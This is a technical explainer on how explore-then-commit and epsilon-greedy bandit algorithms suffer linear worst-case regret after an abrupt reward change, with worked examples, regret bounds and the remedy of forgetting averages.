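# Belief inertia in bandit algorithms: how explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy fail after an abrupt change

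## The bandit problem, regret and breakpoints

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, which in this report is an algorithm, picks one of K options in each of T rounds and receives a reward. It has to try an option to learn its value. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and has to decide which to play next. Researchers call each option an arm and say that the learner plays or pulls it.

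Medical trials originally motivated the bandit problem, with treatments as arms and the patient's health as the reward. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds examples from the web, such as a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, and a shop that picks a price for an app and tracks its revenue. In the basic problem, the learner sees only the reward from the arm it chose, which the textbook calls bandit feedback. The news site, for example, learns whether a visitor clicked on the headline it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. The shop learns a little more, since a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one. An investor who puts one dollar into one stock every morning has the easiest problem, since the evening's prices show how every other stock would have done.

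Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each arm has a mean reward in each round, and an environment is stationary if every arm's reward distribution stays the same in all rounds. An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward.

### Estimating the arms

The learner does not know the means. The usual estimate is the empirical mean:

empirical mean of arm a = (sum of the rewards observed from a) ÷ (number of times the learner has played a)

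In a stationary environment this is a good estimate, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n plays. But each round spent improving the estimate of a poor arm could have been spent playing a good one. Playing the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation, and playing another arm to learn more about it is called exploration. Every bandit algorithm divides the rounds between the two in some way.

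A learner that only exploits can fail even when the reward distributions never change. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two arms. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner plays each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher empirical mean. With probability 1/4, the second arm gives 0 on its one trial. Its empirical mean is then 0 while the first arm's stays at 1/2, so the learner never plays the second arm again. In every later round, it receives 1/4 less in expectation than it would from the second arm. If the learner saw both arms' rewards in every round, the unlucky first draw would soon stop mattering.

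### Breakpoints and dynamic regret

In practice, reward distributions often change over time. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) mentions a radio user looking for a free channel, where each channel's chance of being free varies over time, and a website whose visitors lose interest in one story and take up another. The paper studies piecewise-stationary environments, in which the reward distributions stay fixed between abrupt changes at unknown rounds. A breakpoint is a round at which the distribution of at least one arm changes, and Γ is the number of breakpoints.

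The learner isn't told when a breakpoint occurs, and an arm can change while the learner is playing another one. In a stationary problem, each arm can be modeled as a tape of rewards, where each play takes the next entry regardless of the round in which it happens. With breakpoints, the reward also depends on the round, so an arm left unplayed for a thousand rounds may have a different reward distribution when the learner returns to it.

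Changes also affect the yardstick. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward that the learner gave up by comparison with some ideal player. In a stationary problem the ideal player picks the arm with the highest mean and stays with it. When the best arm changes, this comparison can flatter a learner absurdly. Take two arms and 1,000 rounds, and let the first arm pay 1 and the second 0 for the first 500 rounds, and the reverse afterwards. Either arm, played throughout, earns 500. A learner that plays the first arm for all 1,000 rounds therefore does exactly as well as the best fixed arm, although it earned nothing in the second half. Garivier and Moulines compare the learner instead with a player who always has the arm that is best in the current round. This is dynamic regret. Write μ(a, t) for the mean reward of arm a in round t, and Aₜ for the arm that the learner plays in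 that round. Then

R(T) = E[ Σₜ ( maxₐ μ(a, t) − μ(Aₜ, t) ) ], with the sum running over t = 1, …, T.

Each term is the best current mean minus the mean of the chosen arm. The expectation E averages over the noise in the rewards and any random choices the algorithm makes. In the example, the learner's dynamic regret is 500. In a stationary environment the two comparisons agree, because the same arm is best in every round.

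*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that dynamic regret cannot be bounded without additional restrictions on the environment. Suppose that before each round a fair coin decides which of two arms pays 1 and which pays 0. Past rewards then carry no information about the next round. Every learner earns 1/2 per round on average, while the ideal player earns 1, so the expected regret over T rounds is T/2 for any algorithm. Limiting the number of breakpoints rules out such environments and makes it possible to determine how badly an algorithm does when the environment changes only once or a few times.

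### Worst-case regret

An instance specifies the reward distribution of every arm in every round. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) define an algorithm's worst-case regret as the largest dynamic regret (strictly, the supremum) it suffers on any instance with at most Γ breakpoints. One can imagine an adversary who knows the algorithm, but not the outcomes of its random draws, and chooses the most damaging instance before the first round.

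The class with at most one breakpoint also contains every instance with none, so an algorithm must handle both cases without being told which one applies. An algorithm that constantly rechecks every arm would detect a change quickly, but the rechecking adds regret on stationary instances too. The "at most" also means that worst-case regret can never fall as Γ grows, since a larger Γ only gives the adversary more instances to choose from.

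Regret in any round is at most 1, so total regret is at most T. A learner that ignores its observations and picks an arm uniformly at random in each round picks the best arm once in K rounds on average, so its dynamic regret is at most (1 − 1/K)T on any instance. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, is therefore achievable without learning anything. The minimum requirement for a bandit algorithm is sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to 0 as T grows. If worst-case regret is linear, that average stays above some fixed positive level however long the game lasts, and in this sense the algorithm has failed to learn.

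Linear worst-case regret shows that the algorithm has no useful guarantee over the class. It does not describe typical performance. It also does not imply that the algorithm keeps losing indefinitely in some single environment, because the damaging instance may differ for each T, with the breakpoint placed to suit the length of the game.

Worst-case regret is a maximum over problem instances, so one bad instance is enough to prove a lower bound on it. Mendelson and Tadmor build their lower bounds from very simple instances with noiseless rewards, where an arm's reward is always exactly 0 or always exactly 1 between breakpoints. Such a reward distribution is degenerate but legitimate, and a lower bound proved this way is as valid as one proved with a more realistic instance. Noiseless rewards also make the failure easier to diagnose, because bad luck with the rewards cannot explain the loss.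 A single pull reveals an arm's current reward, so if the algorithm still plays the wrong arm for most of the game, the cause is when it samples the arms or how it uses the rewards it observes.

### The stationary benchmark

Some regret is unavoidable even if the reward distributions never change. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that for any algorithm, and any K and T, there is a stationary instance on which expected regret is at least of order √(KT). The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives an explicit lower bound of √(KT)/20 and briefly explains the rate.

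Suppose every arm is a coin flip that pays 1 with probability 1/2, except for one arm that pays slightly more often. With T plays shared among K arms, at least one arm receives no more than T/K of them. After n flips, the observed share of successes typically differs from the true probability by about 1/√n, so with T/K flips the learner cannot reliably detect an advantage of about √(K/T). If the adversary gives an advantage of that size to an arm that the learner has neglected, the learner will miss it for much of the game and lose about √(K/T) per round, or about √(KT) over T rounds. A larger advantage would increase the loss per round, but the learner would find it sooner. A smaller one would be harder to find, but missing it would cause little loss. The full proof takes more work because the learner uses earlier results to choose which arm to play next.

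For ten arms and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 1,000, or 1 per cent of the maximum loss. For ten million rounds it is 10,000, or 0.1 per cent, so the loss per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows. An algorithm that the textbook credits to Audibert and Bubeck (2010) attains this benchmark up to a constant factor.

The √(KT) bound depends on noise, unlike the bounds that involve a breakpoint. If rewards were noiseless and never changed, a learner that knew this could try each arm once and make no further mistakes. Stationary instances belong to every class with at most Γ breakpoints, so the √(KT) bound also holds for all of those classes. A few breakpoints raise the unavoidable regret, but it remains sublinear. Linear regret after a single change is therefore due to the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the problem.

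### Two causes of a stale choice

After a breakpoint, a learner may keep playing an arm that is no longer the best. This happens for two reasons, which require different remedies.

One difficulty is that the learner gets no new observations of the arms it isn't playing. Suppose it has settled on an arm that pays 1/2, and a neglected arm rises from 0 to 1. The chosen arm still pays 1/2, so the learner sees no sign of the change, and its record of the neglected arm stays out of date. This problem comes entirely from bandit feedback, and a learner that saw every arm's reward would not have it. Mendelson and Tadmor describe the earlier lower bounds for changing environments as resting on this effect, in what they call infrequent sampling arguments. An algorithm that does well in a stationary environment must play the inferior arms rarely. There must then be long stretches in which it does not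 play some inferior arm, and the adversary puts the change inside one of them.

The other reason is that fresh observations do arrive, but the old ones outweigh them. An empirical mean gives equal weight to every observation, however old. When the n-th reward r comes in, the update is

new mean = old mean + (r − old mean)/n,

so each observation moves the estimate less than the one before it would have done. In a stationary environment that is just what one wants, since it averages the noise away. After a breakpoint it is a handicap. Take an arm that has paid 0 on each of 100 plays and from now on pays 1. The first 1 lifts its empirical mean from 0 to 1/101, or about 0.01. After ten of them the mean is 10/110, or about 0.09. It takes 100 ones to bring it to 1/2, and 900 to bring it to 0.9. A learner with no record of this arm would have put its mean at 1 after a single play.

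The same arithmetic applies when an arm gets worse. If an arm has returned 100 ones and then drops to 0, it takes 100 zeros to bring its empirical mean down to 1/2. The learner is playing this arm and observes every zero, so the loss is not due to a lack of data.

When both causes are present, their effects multiply. Suppose the favourite always returns a reward of 1/2, the improved arm's record contains 100 old zeros, and the learner tries that arm once every 20 rounds. The improved arm needs about 100 new plays to match the favourite's average, which takes about 2,000 rounds. The learner plays the favourite in 1,900 of those rounds and loses 1/2 each time, for a total loss of 950. Without the old zeros, it would have switched after its first trial of the improved arm, within 20 rounds.

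Mendelson and Tadmor introduced the term belief inertia for this resistance of old averages to new evidence, in a paper first posted in November 2025 and since revised. The "belief" is the set of stored averages by which the algorithm ranks the arms. They demonstrate the pattern in particular algorithms but do not prove that it occurs in all learning algorithms. Philosophers had already used the term for a problem unrelated to bandits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, belief inertia means that someone whose initial probability for a hypothesis is the whole range from 0 to 1 still has that whole range after any amount of ordinary evidence. That problem goes back at least to Isaac Levi's work of 1980.

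Mendelson and Tadmor use the term "belief inertia" rather broadly. They also apply it to explore-then-commit, an algorithm that ignores new rewards once it has chosen an arm. Old observations determine its choice, but they never have to outweigh new ones.

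## Explore-then-commit never revisits its choice

Explore-then-commit (ETC) does all of its exploration first and all of its exploitation afterwards. It needs one number, m, which the designer fixes in advance:

1. Play each of the K arms m times, which takes mK rounds.
2. Compute each arm's empirical mean from its m rewards.
3. Play the arm with the highest empirical mean in every remaining round.

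Rewards received during step 3 don't affect the algorithm's choices. Many companies run website tests this way. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, describe a firm that shows two page layouts equally often during a trial period, then displays the apparent winner for the rest of the month.

### Choosing m when nothing changes

If m is too small, the algorithm may commit to the wrong arm. If it is too large, the algorithm spends too many rounds on arms that it could already have ruled out. Garivier and colleagues work out the best compromise for two arms whose rewards follow normal distributions with variance 1, when the designer knows both the horizon T and the gap Δ. After m plays of each arm, the difference between the two empirical means has expectation Δ and variance 2/m, so it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−Δ√(m/2)), where Φ is the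 standard normal distribution function. The regret is therefore

R(T) = Δ · [ m + (T − 2m) · Φ(−Δ√(m/2)) ].

The first term grows with m, while the error probability falls roughly like exp(−mΔ²/4). The balance lies at

m = (2/Δ²) · W(T²Δ⁴/(32π)), rounded up,

where W(y) is the number w that solves w·eʷ = y. For Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000 this gives m = 283. The algorithm then commits to the wrong arm with a probability of about 0.9 per cent, and its regret is about 73: 57 from exploration and 16 from the risk of a wrong commitment. Playing the worse arm throughout would cost 2,000.

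As T grows, the best m slowly approaches (4/Δ²) ln T, and the regret slowly approaches (4/Δ) ln T. In the example, the limiting formula would give m = 184 instead of 73. Exploring too little greatly increases regret in the long run. With half the limiting value of m, regret grows almost as fast as √T instead of ln T.

A designer rarely knows the gap, and without it nobody can evaluate the formula for m. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, which calls the algorithm Explore-First, derives a choice of m that works for every gap. After m plays, an arm's empirical mean almost certainly lies within √(2 ln T/m) of its true mean. If the algorithm commits to the worse of two arms, the errors in the two estimates must together have covered the gap, so the gap is at most 2√(2 ln T/m). A wrong commitment can therefore cost only about √(ln T/m) per round, and total regret is at most of order

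m + T√(ln T/m).

The two terms are equal when m is T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), and regret is then of the same order. With K arms, the bound becomes T^(2/3)(K ln T)^(1/3), up to a constant. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas √T is 1,000. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3 if it fixes its exploration schedule without regard to the rewards.

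### The price of committing

The designer can avoid most of this extra loss by using the data to decide when to stop exploring. Garivier and colleagues analyse a two-armed version that requires T but not Δ. It plays the arms alternately and, after each pair of plays, commits if the difference between the empirical means is at least √(8 ln(T/t)/t), where t is the number of rounds so far. Exploration therefore ends sooner when the gap is larger. The regret never exceeds 32√T + 2Δ, so it matches the stationary benchmark up to a constant factor.

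For a fixed gap and a long horizon, the regret of the best algorithm of each type is approximately C·ln(T)/Δ, with these values of C:

| | Commits after a fixed m | Commits when the data suffice | Never has to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | none | 4 | 2 |

The entry "none" means that no fixed m gives logarithmic regret for every gap. The last two columns differ by a factor of two in both rows because ETC commits. When the gap is unknown, the factor comes from how precisely the better arm's mean is estimated. An algorithm that doesn't have to commit plays the better arm most of the time, which adds no regret, so nearly all the uncertainty in its comparison comes from the worse arm. ETC has played both arms equally often when it commits, so both estimates are equally noisy and the variance of their difference is twice as large. It therefore needs twice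 as many plays of the worse arm to reach the same confidence.

The proof requires ETC to alternate between the arms while it explores. Without a rule like this, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) also points out, an algorithm that never stops exploring would formally count as ETC, and ETC would no longer be a distinct class. The factor also depends on the number of arms. If all the inferior arms are equally bad, Garivier and colleagues show that a well-designed ETC algorithm with K arms loses at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the unavoidable amount, or 1.33 times for ten arms. In their simulations with two arms and a gap of 0.2, the version for unknown gaps did very well on short horizons and fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10. The extra loss from committing is therefore tolerable in a stationary environment.

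### One breakpoint

Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single change is enough to make ETC's worst-case regret linear in T. For every K ≥ 2 and every m ≤ T/K, the worst-case regret with at most one breakpoint is at least T − m, and therefore at least (1 − 1/K)T.

The proof uses an instance in which arm K always gives a reward of 1 during the mK exploration rounds and every other arm gives 0. At the end of exploration, the empirical means are 1 for arm K and 0 for the rest, so the algorithm commits to arm K. From round mK + 1 on, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and every other arm, including arm K, gives 0.

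- During exploration, the algorithm plays each of the K − 1 inferior arms m times and loses 1 each time, for a total of (K − 1)m.
- After the change, it plays arm K in all T − mK remaining rounds and loses 1 each time, for a total of T − mK.

The sum is (K − 1)m + T − mK = T − m. Since m is at most T/K, this is at least T − T/K, which completes the proof.

In an example with two arms, m = 10 and T = 200, arm A gives a reward of 0 and arm B gives a reward of 1 for the first 20 rounds, and the rewards swap from round 21 onwards. The algorithm pulls each arm 10 times during exploration and incurs a regret of 10 from pulling A. It then commits to B and receives no reward for the remaining 180 rounds, which brings its regret to 190. Its total reward is 10, all from exploration, while choosing an arm at random in every round would yield 100 on average.

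Raising m doesn't help much. Each additional play per arm moves K rounds from commitment to exploration, and the algorithm still plays an inferior arm in K − 1 of them, so regret falls by only one round's worth. At the largest value, m = T/K, exploration takes up all T rounds and the algorithm never commits. (The published proof describes the commitment phase as non-empty, which is wrong in this case, but the count still holds.) No breakpoint occurs within those rounds, so the instance is stationary, but the regret is still (1 − 1/K)T because the algorithm has played every arm equally often and never used what it learned.

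That figure is also the worst-case regret of choosing an arm uniformly at random in every round. Even with the best m, ETC therefore has no lower worst-case regret than random choice, and every smaller m gives higher regret. The values of m that work well in a stationary environment are small compared with T, so they give a worst-case loss close to 1 per round.

### When the breakpoint falls elsewhere

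The adversary in the proof knows m and strikes as soon as exploration ends. Less precise timing reduces the damage only in proportion to the rounds that remain. If the same change takes effect in a later round b, the regret is

(K − 1)m + (T − b + 1).

In the 200-round example, a change in round 101 leads to a regret of 110, and a change in round 191 to a regret of 20. If the change round b is equally likely to be any round from 21 to 200, the expected regret is 100.5, about half the maximum. In long games where exploration takes up a small share of the rounds, the expected regret from a randomly timed change is about T/2. The regret is sublinear only if the share of rounds left after the change shrinks to zero as T grows.

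The size of the change also matters. If the new best arm has a mean reward δ higher than the committed arm's, the expected loss after the breakpoint is δ times the number of rounds left. If the committed arm is still the best after the change, there is no loss.

A breakpoint during exploration can be even more harmful than one just after it. Suppose the algorithm explores in blocks, playing A for ten rounds and then B for ten. In the first ten rounds, A's reward is 0 and B's is 1. From round 11, A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.01. The algorithm samples A only before the change, so A's empirical mean is 0 and B's is 0.01, and it commits to B. It plays the worse arm in all 200 rounds, with a regret of 198.1. ETC's regret can therefore exceed the bound T − m.

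### Is the result obvious?

Explore-then-commit stops using new rewards once it commits, so it obviously cannot respond to a later change. Mendelson and Tadmor grant that this result is "not surprising" and present it as preparation for their treatment of other algorithms. It still rules out some repairs that might seem promising.

The theorem covers only a fixed m, but its argument extends to the two-armed stopping rules above, which let the data decide when to commit. The rewards in the instance are noiseless, so the adversary can calculate in advance when the rule will end exploration. If it ends after τ rounds, the algorithm loses τ/2 during exploration and T − τ afterwards, for a total of T − τ/2, which is at least T/2. In the 200-round example, the threshold that Garivier and colleagues use for unknown gaps is 1.03 after 18 rounds and 0.96 after 20. The difference between the empirical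 means is 1 throughout, so the algorithm commits after round 20, as it does with m = 10, and its regret is again 190. Their guarantee of 32√T + 2Δ applies only while the reward distributions stay the same.

Another repair is to let the algorithm keep updating its averages and switch whenever another arm looks better. This would make no difference on this instance, so irrevocable commitment is only part of the problem. B's empirical mean is 1 at the end of exploration and is still 10/190, or about 0.05, after 180 zeros. A's mean is 0 because the algorithm hasn't played A since its reward rose, so the algorithm never switches and its regret is still 190. If A had yielded 0.2 during exploration instead of 0, B's mean would have fallen below A's after 41 zeros, and the regret would have been 49.

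ETC falls short of what is possible, since other algorithms keep regret to order √(KT ln(KT)) on every instance with at most one breakpoint.

### Changing rewards that exploration can predict

ETC can cope with changing rewards if the changes follow a fixed law that the algorithm can learn while it explores. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case. One motivation is personalised recommendation, where a recommendation can change a user's tastes and therefore how they respond to later ones.

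In their model the learner's action in round t is a list of p numbers, uₜ, each either +1 or −1. The environment has a hidden state xₜ, also a list of numbers, which the learner never observes. The reward and the next state are

rₜ = uₜᵀCxₜ + noise, and xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise.

The matrices A, B and C are unknown but never change. The reward of an action still varies from round to round because the state changes, and the state depends on the learner's earlier actions. The system is stable by assumption, so the influence of an action fades geometrically.

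During the H rounds of exploration, the algorithm sets each entry of uₜ by a fair coin toss. It then uses linear regression to estimate how the reward depends on the current action in combination with each of the last L actions. Earlier actions have almost no influence, so an L of order ln T is enough. These estimates suffice for planning, so the algorithm doesn't need to recover A, B and C separately.

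In the second phase, the algorithm commits to a sequence of actions chosen to maximise the total predicted reward over the remaining rounds. Finding the best sequence exactly is NP-hard, so in practice Choi and colleagues use an approximation. Exploration adds regret proportional to H. The estimation error is of order 1/√H and affects up to T later rounds, which adds about T/√H. The sum is smallest when H is of order T^(2/3), and regret is then also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Choi and colleagues give the order as pT^(2/3) in the abstract of their AISTATS 2026 version, where they include the dependence on the size of the action.

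In simulations with a three-dimensional state and p = 2, regret closely followed the T^(2/3) curve. It grew almost linearly when the algorithm planned its sequence with a cruder method, so in this setting accurate estimates help little unless the algorithm also plans well.

Unlike the dynamic regret defined earlier, this regret compares the algorithm with the best sequence of actions that a player who knew the matrices could fix in advance. More importantly, the guarantee depends on the matrices staying the same. If every entry of C changed sign just after exploration, the expected reward of every planned action would change sign too. The algorithm would still follow its plan, and would lose on average as much as it would otherwise have gained. A breakpoint in the matrices therefore harms the algorithm in the same way as a breakpoint in the rewards in the basic problem.

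Committing adds regret even while the law holds. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduce regret in the same model from order T^(2/3) to order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. They divide the game into short blocks of actions and update the estimates after each block. They attribute the higher regret of ETC to its separate phases, since it explores without trying to earn reward and doesn't use what it observes after committing to improve its plan. In experiments on two simulated systems, their algorithm accumulated reward faster than ETC, and its lead grew over time in the system where the effects of past actions faded slowly. But it gives old and new blocks equal weight in its estimates, so it also relies on a law that doesn't change.

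## Epsilon-greedy keeps exploring and still recovers slowly

Explore-then-commit fails after a change partly because it stops trying the other arms. Epsilon-greedy never stops. It also updates its averages after every reward, so none of its choices is final. It needs one number, ε, between 0 and 1:

1. Play each arm once.
2. In every later round, pick an arm uniformly at random with probability ε. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest empirical mean.

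When the learner explores, it picks at random from all K arms, including the current favourite, so it plays each of the other arms with probability ε/K per round. With two arms and ε = 0.1, it tries the other arm about once every 20 rounds.

### Exploration when nothing changes

A constant ε is wasteful in a stationary environment. With two arms, random picks alone cost the learner εΔ/2 per round on average, however well it already knows the arms, so its regret grows linearly. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point this out and let exploration fade instead. In round t, their version explores with probability

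εₜ = cK/t, or 1 if cK/t is larger than 1.

The learner then plays each inferior arm in round t with probability about c/t. Since the sum of 1/t over T rounds is roughly ln T, regret grows only logarithmically. The proof holds only if c is large enough, for instance above 5/d², where d is a lower bound on the smallest gap, so the designer must know something about the gaps in advance.

Auer and his co-authors tested this version on seven problems with two or ten arms, over 100,000 rounds and 100 runs each. They gave it the true gap and searched for the best constant on each problem. Tuned this way, it almost always did better than two algorithms based on upper confidence bounds. The main exceptions were two of the ten-armed problems, because epsilon-greedy spends as many random trials on a very poor arm as on a nearly optimal one. No single constant worked reasonably well on all seven problems,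 and performance usually dropped quickly as the constant moved away from its best value.

Garivier and Moulines observe that the less a policy explores, the longer it may keep playing a poor arm after a change. A designer who expects a change might therefore keep ε constant instead of letting it decay, and accept a steady loss from exploration to protect against a longer run of poor choices later. With two arms and ε = 0.01, that steady loss is at most half a per cent of the maximum loss.

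### The T/8 lower bound

Mendelson and Tadmor prove that continued exploration doesn't prevent linear regret in the worst case. For every K ≥ 2 and every ε from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret of epsilon-greedy with at most one breakpoint is at least T/8.

In their instance, arm 1 always pays 1/2. Arm 2 pays 0 during the K initial rounds and the N rounds after them, then pays 1 for the rest of the game. Any other arms always pay 0. N is (T − K)/2, rounded down, so the change comes about halfway through.

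Before the change, arm 1 has an empirical mean of 1/2 and the others have empirical means of 0, so the greedy choice is always arm 1. The learner plays arm 2 only when it explores and picks that arm at random. The number of times this happens in the N rounds, B₀, follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability ε/K. Including the initial play, arm 2 has produced B = B₀ + 1 zeros by the time of the change.

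After the change, arm 2 returns a 1 on every play. After y ones, its empirical mean is y/(B + y), which is below 1/2 exactly when y is less than B. Arm 2 therefore needs as many ones as it has zeros before its mean can match arm 1's. Until then, the learner plays arm 2 only when it picks an arm at random. Let Y be the number of random picks that fall on arm 2 in the N rounds after the change. If Y is at most B₀, arm 1 is still the favourite after those rounds.

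B₀ and Y both count random picks of arm 2 over N rounds at the rate ε/K. They are independent and have the same distribution, so Y is as likely to be below B₀ as above it. They can also be equal, so Y is at most B₀ with probability at least 1/2. The learner therefore still has the wrong favourite with probability at least 1/2 in each of the N rounds after the change.

With two arms, the learner plays arm 1 with probability 1 − ε/2 if its favourite is wrong and ε/2 if its favourite is right. These probabilities average 1/2 for any ε. The wrong favourite is at least as likely as the right one, so the learner plays arm 1 at least half the time. It loses 1/2 each time it does, so its expected loss is at least 1/4 per round. With more arms the loss is no smaller, because a random pick of arm 3 or any later arm now loses 1.

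The N rounds after the change add at least N/4 to the regret, and the initial plays of the K − 1 inferior arms add 1/2 each. Since T is at most 2N + K + 1, these contributions sum to at least T/8.

The first version of the paper used two instances instead. In the one for ε up to 4K/T, the best arm changes right after the initial plays, and in the one for larger ε, it changes halfway through.

### Why tuning ε does not help

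The proof never uses the value of ε, because ε controls both sides of the comparison. A larger ε makes the learner sample arm 2 more often after the change, but it has also made the learner collect more zeros from arm 2 before the change. If the game went on long enough, the average time to recover would be

(1 + Nε/K) zeros to match × K/ε rounds per play of arm 2 = N + K/ε rounds.

Only the small second term depends on ε. For two arms and T = 10,000, N is 4,999, and ε has the following effect.

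| ε | Average number of old zeros | Average rounds to recover | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 5,199 | 1,263 |
| 0.1 | 251 | 5,019 | 1,375 |
| 0.5 | 1,251 | 5,003 | 1,875 |

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 increases exploration fiftyfold but shortens the recovery by less than 4 per cent. The last column includes the regret from exploring before the change, as does a finer version of Mendelson and Tadmor's bound. For ε = 0.1, the initial play of arm 2 adds 0.5 to the regret. Each of the next 4,999 rounds adds 0.025 on average, because the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.05 and loses 1/2 when it does. Each of the 4,999 rounds after the change adds at least 0.25. The bound is therefore 0.5 + 4,999 × 0.275, or about 1,375.

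The actual loss is considerably higher. The proof allows for a learner that has the right favourite half the time from the first round after the change, but a real learner almost never recovers that early. With ε = 0.1, the recovery time averages 5,019 rounds with a standard deviation of about 440, so the learner has the wrong favourite for nearly the whole second half. A normal approximation gives an expected regret of about 2,430, close to a quarter of T.

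Regret is higher still when the two arms swap outright, as in the explore-then-commit example, where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0 until halfway, and the reverse afterwards. Arm 1's average now falls while arm 2's rises. After s further rounds the two averages are about N/(N + s) and s/(N + s), so they cross only when s reaches N. The learner again needs about as many rounds to recover as it spent before the change, and this time it loses 1 per round instead of 1/2. Its regret is then close to T/2, which is also what random choice would lose. The T/8 in the theorem shows that regret is linear for every ε, but the actual regret can be much larger.

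Smaller changes take longer to overcome. If the favourite gives a steady reward of f and the other arm rises from a to b, recovery takes about N(f − a)/(b − f) rounds. With f = 1/2 and a = 0, recovery takes about N rounds if the other arm rises to 1, and about 5N if it rises to 0.6. The learner loses 0.5 per round in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so it loses about N/2 in total either way, provided that the game lasts long enough. For a small ε, the total loss is about N times the old gap, f − a, regardless of how much the arm improves.

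### How long each algorithm takes to recover

Unlike explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy keeps exploring, so it eventually switches arms if the game continues for about as long after the change as before it. An early change therefore does it much less harm.

With the same two arms, ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, suppose the change comes after 1,000 rounds. By direct calculation, epsilon-greedy recovers after about 1,020 more rounds and loses about 710 over the whole game, including about 225 from ordinary exploration. An explore-then-commit learner that has settled on arm 1 loses 4,500 after the change. If the change comes after 5,000 rounds, the two lose similar amounts because epsilon-greedy has hardly any time left to benefit from its recovery.

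With fading exploration, recovery takes far longer. Let ε fall as cK/t. The first cK rounds are entirely random and give arm 2 about c zeros. From then until round N, the learner plays arm 2 with probability c/t in round t, which adds about c·ln(N/(cK)) zeros. After the change, arm 2 collects about c·ln(t/N) ones by round t. The ones catch up with the zeros when

ln(t/N) = 1 + ln(N/(cK)), which gives t = eN²/(cK).

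Recovery time is now proportional to the square of N. For a gap of 1/2, c should exceed 5/d², which gives a value of about 20. With two arms and a change at round 5,000, arm 2 has collected about 117 zeros by the time of the change. It gains only about 14 ones between rounds 5,000 and 10,000, and it catches up near round 1.7 million. Chance can easily double or halve that last figure.

This learner has an even chance of trying arm 2, the improved arm, within about 180 rounds of the change, and each new trial returns a 1. But the trials become rarer, so the 1s take a long time to offset the 117 zeros recorded when trials were frequent. When N is large, a change halfway through the game leaves the learner favouring the wrong arm almost until the end, so its regret is linear, as it is with a constant ε.

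*Diminishing Exploration* (2024) describes a similar effect in ordinary bandit algorithms. Once they have explored an environment enough, they commit to the best-known arm, "perhaps softly", and an unnoticed change does little to break that commitment. Epsilon-greedy with fading exploration commits softly in this way. It would play every arm infinitely often in an infinite game, but over any realistic horizon it behaves much like an algorithm that has fully committed.

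### Averages that forget

The delay arises because each new reward moves a plain average less than the one before. A common alternative uses a constant step size α between 0 and 1:

new estimate = old estimate + α(r − old estimate).

With a constant step size α, each new reward moves the estimate a fraction α of the way toward that reward. An old reward's weight is multiplied by 1 − α each time that arm is played again. With α = 0.1, the weight halves roughly every seven plays.

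On Mendelson and Tadmor's instance, arm 2's estimate is 0 when the change comes, and it makes no difference whether 20 zeros or 20,000 produced it. After n ones the estimate is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. It reaches 1/2 after about 0.69/α plays, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A random pick falls on arm 2 once in K/ε rounds on average, so recovery takes about

0.69K/(αε) rounds.

The formula no longer depends on how long the learner ran before the change. For two arms with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs seven plays of arm 2, or about 140 rounds. The next table compares this with the other rules, for two arms and a change after N rounds. Its entries are calculated from the rules, not taken from published measurements.

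| Rule | Rounds from change to recovery | N = 5,000 | N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | never | never | never |
| Plain averages, ε falling as 40/t | about eN²/40 | 1.7 million | 170 million |
| Plain averages, ε = 0.1 | about N + 20 | 5,020 | 50,020 |
| Step size α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | about 140 | 140 | 140 |

Now that the past no longer matters, tuning ε helps. Suppose recovery takes n plays of arm 2. With two arms, random picks cost about εT/4 over the game, and the wait for recovery costs about n/ε, since it lasts 2n/ε rounds at a loss of 1/2 each. The sum

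εT/4 + n/ε

is smallest at ε = 2√(n/T), where it equals √(nT). For a fixed α, the loss on this instance is therefore of order √T instead of T. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the best ε is about 0.053 and the loss is about 265. With the same ε and plain averages, the learner would lose about 2,400.

### What noise adds

The noiseless instance understates the downside of forgetting. With α = 1, the estimate is the last reward, so the learner recovers after one play and the loss over 10,000 rounds falls to about 100. In a noisy environment, the same learner would abandon a good arm after a single unlucky draw.

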